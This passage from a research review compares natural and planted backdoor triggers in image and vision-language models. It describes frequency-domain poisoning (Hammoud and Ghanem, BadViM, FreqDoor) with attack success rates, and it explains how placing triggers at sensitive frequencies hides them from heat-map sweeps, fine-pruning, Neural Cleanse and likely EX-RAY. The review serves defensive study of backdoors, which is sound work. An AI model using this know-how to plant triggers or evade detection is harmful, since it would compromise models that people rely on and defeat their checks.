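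These are differences of degree. Retraining also made natural patches much less effective in the clean network that Tao and colleagues tried to repair. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing planted triggers an unsolved problem, because some of the vulnerability may remain after a repair. They also found very little research on natural triggers in language models, so it is unknown whether the gap exists in those models.

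### Planting triggers where a network is already weak

Some attackers use a network's natural weaknesses to choose their triggers, which makes natural and planted triggers harder to separate. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, trained a clean network and made a Fourier heat map to find the frequencies that caused the most errors. They then set those frequencies to fixed values in some of the training images, gave these images a false label, and trained a new network on the altered data.

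To test whether the choice of frequency mattered, Hammoud and Ghanem repeated the attack on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with random frequencies and with the least sensitive ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker had altered 1% or 2% of the training images. The typical change to a pixel is on a scale of 0 to 255 and was converted from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

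| Frequencies | Typical pixel change | ASR, 1% altered | ASR, 2% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 1.1 | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Random, first set | 1.1 | 53.9% | 60.5% |
| Random, second set | 1.2 | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Least sensitive, small change | 0.7 | 22.6% | 56.0% |
| Least sensitive, large change | 7.0 | 0.3% | 92.8% |

With changes of about the same size, the sensitive frequencies gave an ASR more than 30 percentage points higher than random ones. The least sensitive frequencies could also work well, but only with a much larger change and more altered images. The jump from 0.3% to 92.8% suggests that results can vary sharply between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

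The table also shows that several planted triggers had an ASR of only 54–66%, well below the best natural patches. A tester who treated every trigger below 80% as natural would have misclassified them.

The natural weakness alone did not make the network predict the target label. When the attacker had altered only 0.5% of the ImageNet training images, the trigger at the most sensitive frequencies had an ASR of 0.17%. The network still had to learn the association from falsely labeled images, but it needed fewer of them when the trigger used frequencies it already responded to strongly.

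Planting the trigger at the most sensitive frequencies also helps to hide it from a frequency sweep. When Hammoud and Ghanem planted triggers at random frequencies, the heat map had spots of high error at those frequencies. Triggers at the least sensitive frequencies increased the error over much of the map. Triggers at the most sensitive frequencies left the map closest to that of the clean network, with only a mild increase in error at some frequencies.

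In a CIFAR-10 network, the planted trigger also survived fine-pruning, and Neural Cleanse did not detect it. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning hardly affected natural patches either. Compressing the images as JPEGs almost eliminated the planted trigger's effect, but an attacker could prevent this by including compressed images in the altered training data.

*BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) used a similar method on Vision Mamba, a network that processes an image patch by patch and updates a running summary. The effect of a single altered patch fades as the network processes later ones, so *BadViM* spread the trigger over the whole image at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. It repeatedly updated the heat map and the trigger during training. On a small Vision Mamba network, the trigger had an ASR of 99.8% for CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for a subset of ImageNet.

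Wu and Zhang also trained the network so that images with the trigger produced nearly the same internal state as real images of the target class. EX-RAY depends on a difference between those states, so it would probably work poorly against this attack. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, unlike in Liu and colleagues' version. Wu and Zhang did not compare their trigger with one at random frequencies, so their results don't show how much the choice of frequency helped.

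A planted trigger can also depend on particular frequencies even if the attacker did not choose them from a heat map. *FreqDoor* (2026) describes a backdoor in vision-language models and tests its trigger one frequency band at a time. In InstructBLIP, the low frequencies alone gave an ASR of 50.4%, compared with 4.0% for the middle band and 3.2% for the high band. But the low-frequency part also changed the image far more, so the test does not show that the model was more sensitive to low frequencies at equal strength. This makes it weaker evidence of overlap than Hammoud and Ghanem's comparison.

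### What the two sides disagree about

Tao and colleagues argue that natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because "both can be equally exploited", so their definition of a backdoor vulnerability doesn't depend on its origin. Even if attackers can exploit both equally, natural and planted triggers may have different mechanisms or respond differently to the same repairs. Tao and colleagues found that defences against planted triggers mostly failed on natural ones.

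The word "equally" is too strong, however. Attacking a clean model requires no access to its training, but only someone who plants a trigger can freely choose what it looks like and which wrong label it causes.

Reese and colleagues wanted to know whether natural triggers had made the programme's "clean" and "poisoned" labels unreliable. They conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" because they are stronger. The results for triggers like the polygons in round 11 support this, since natural triggers succeed at most 80% of the time and planted ones nearly 100%. But this gap does not establish a difference in kind for triggers in general, because a natural patch on ImageNet reaches 93.8% and some planted triggers work only about half the time. Reese and colleagues also acknowledge that natural triggers can have worrying success rates.

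The two groups of researchers therefore agree that natural triggers are a real risk. Their main factual disagreement is about how strong these triggers can be, and a shared test on the same models could resolve it.

Liu and colleagues argue that a trigger's origin matters even when natural and planted triggers work equally well. In their view, users can keep a clean model with natural triggers if they take precautions, but should not use a poisoned model. Poisoning is evidence that somebody meant to cause harm, and that person already knows a trigger that works. A tester who finds a trigger in a downloaded model usually has to infer whether it was planted, and in the TrojAI rounds EX-RAY still flagged 3–11% of the clean models.
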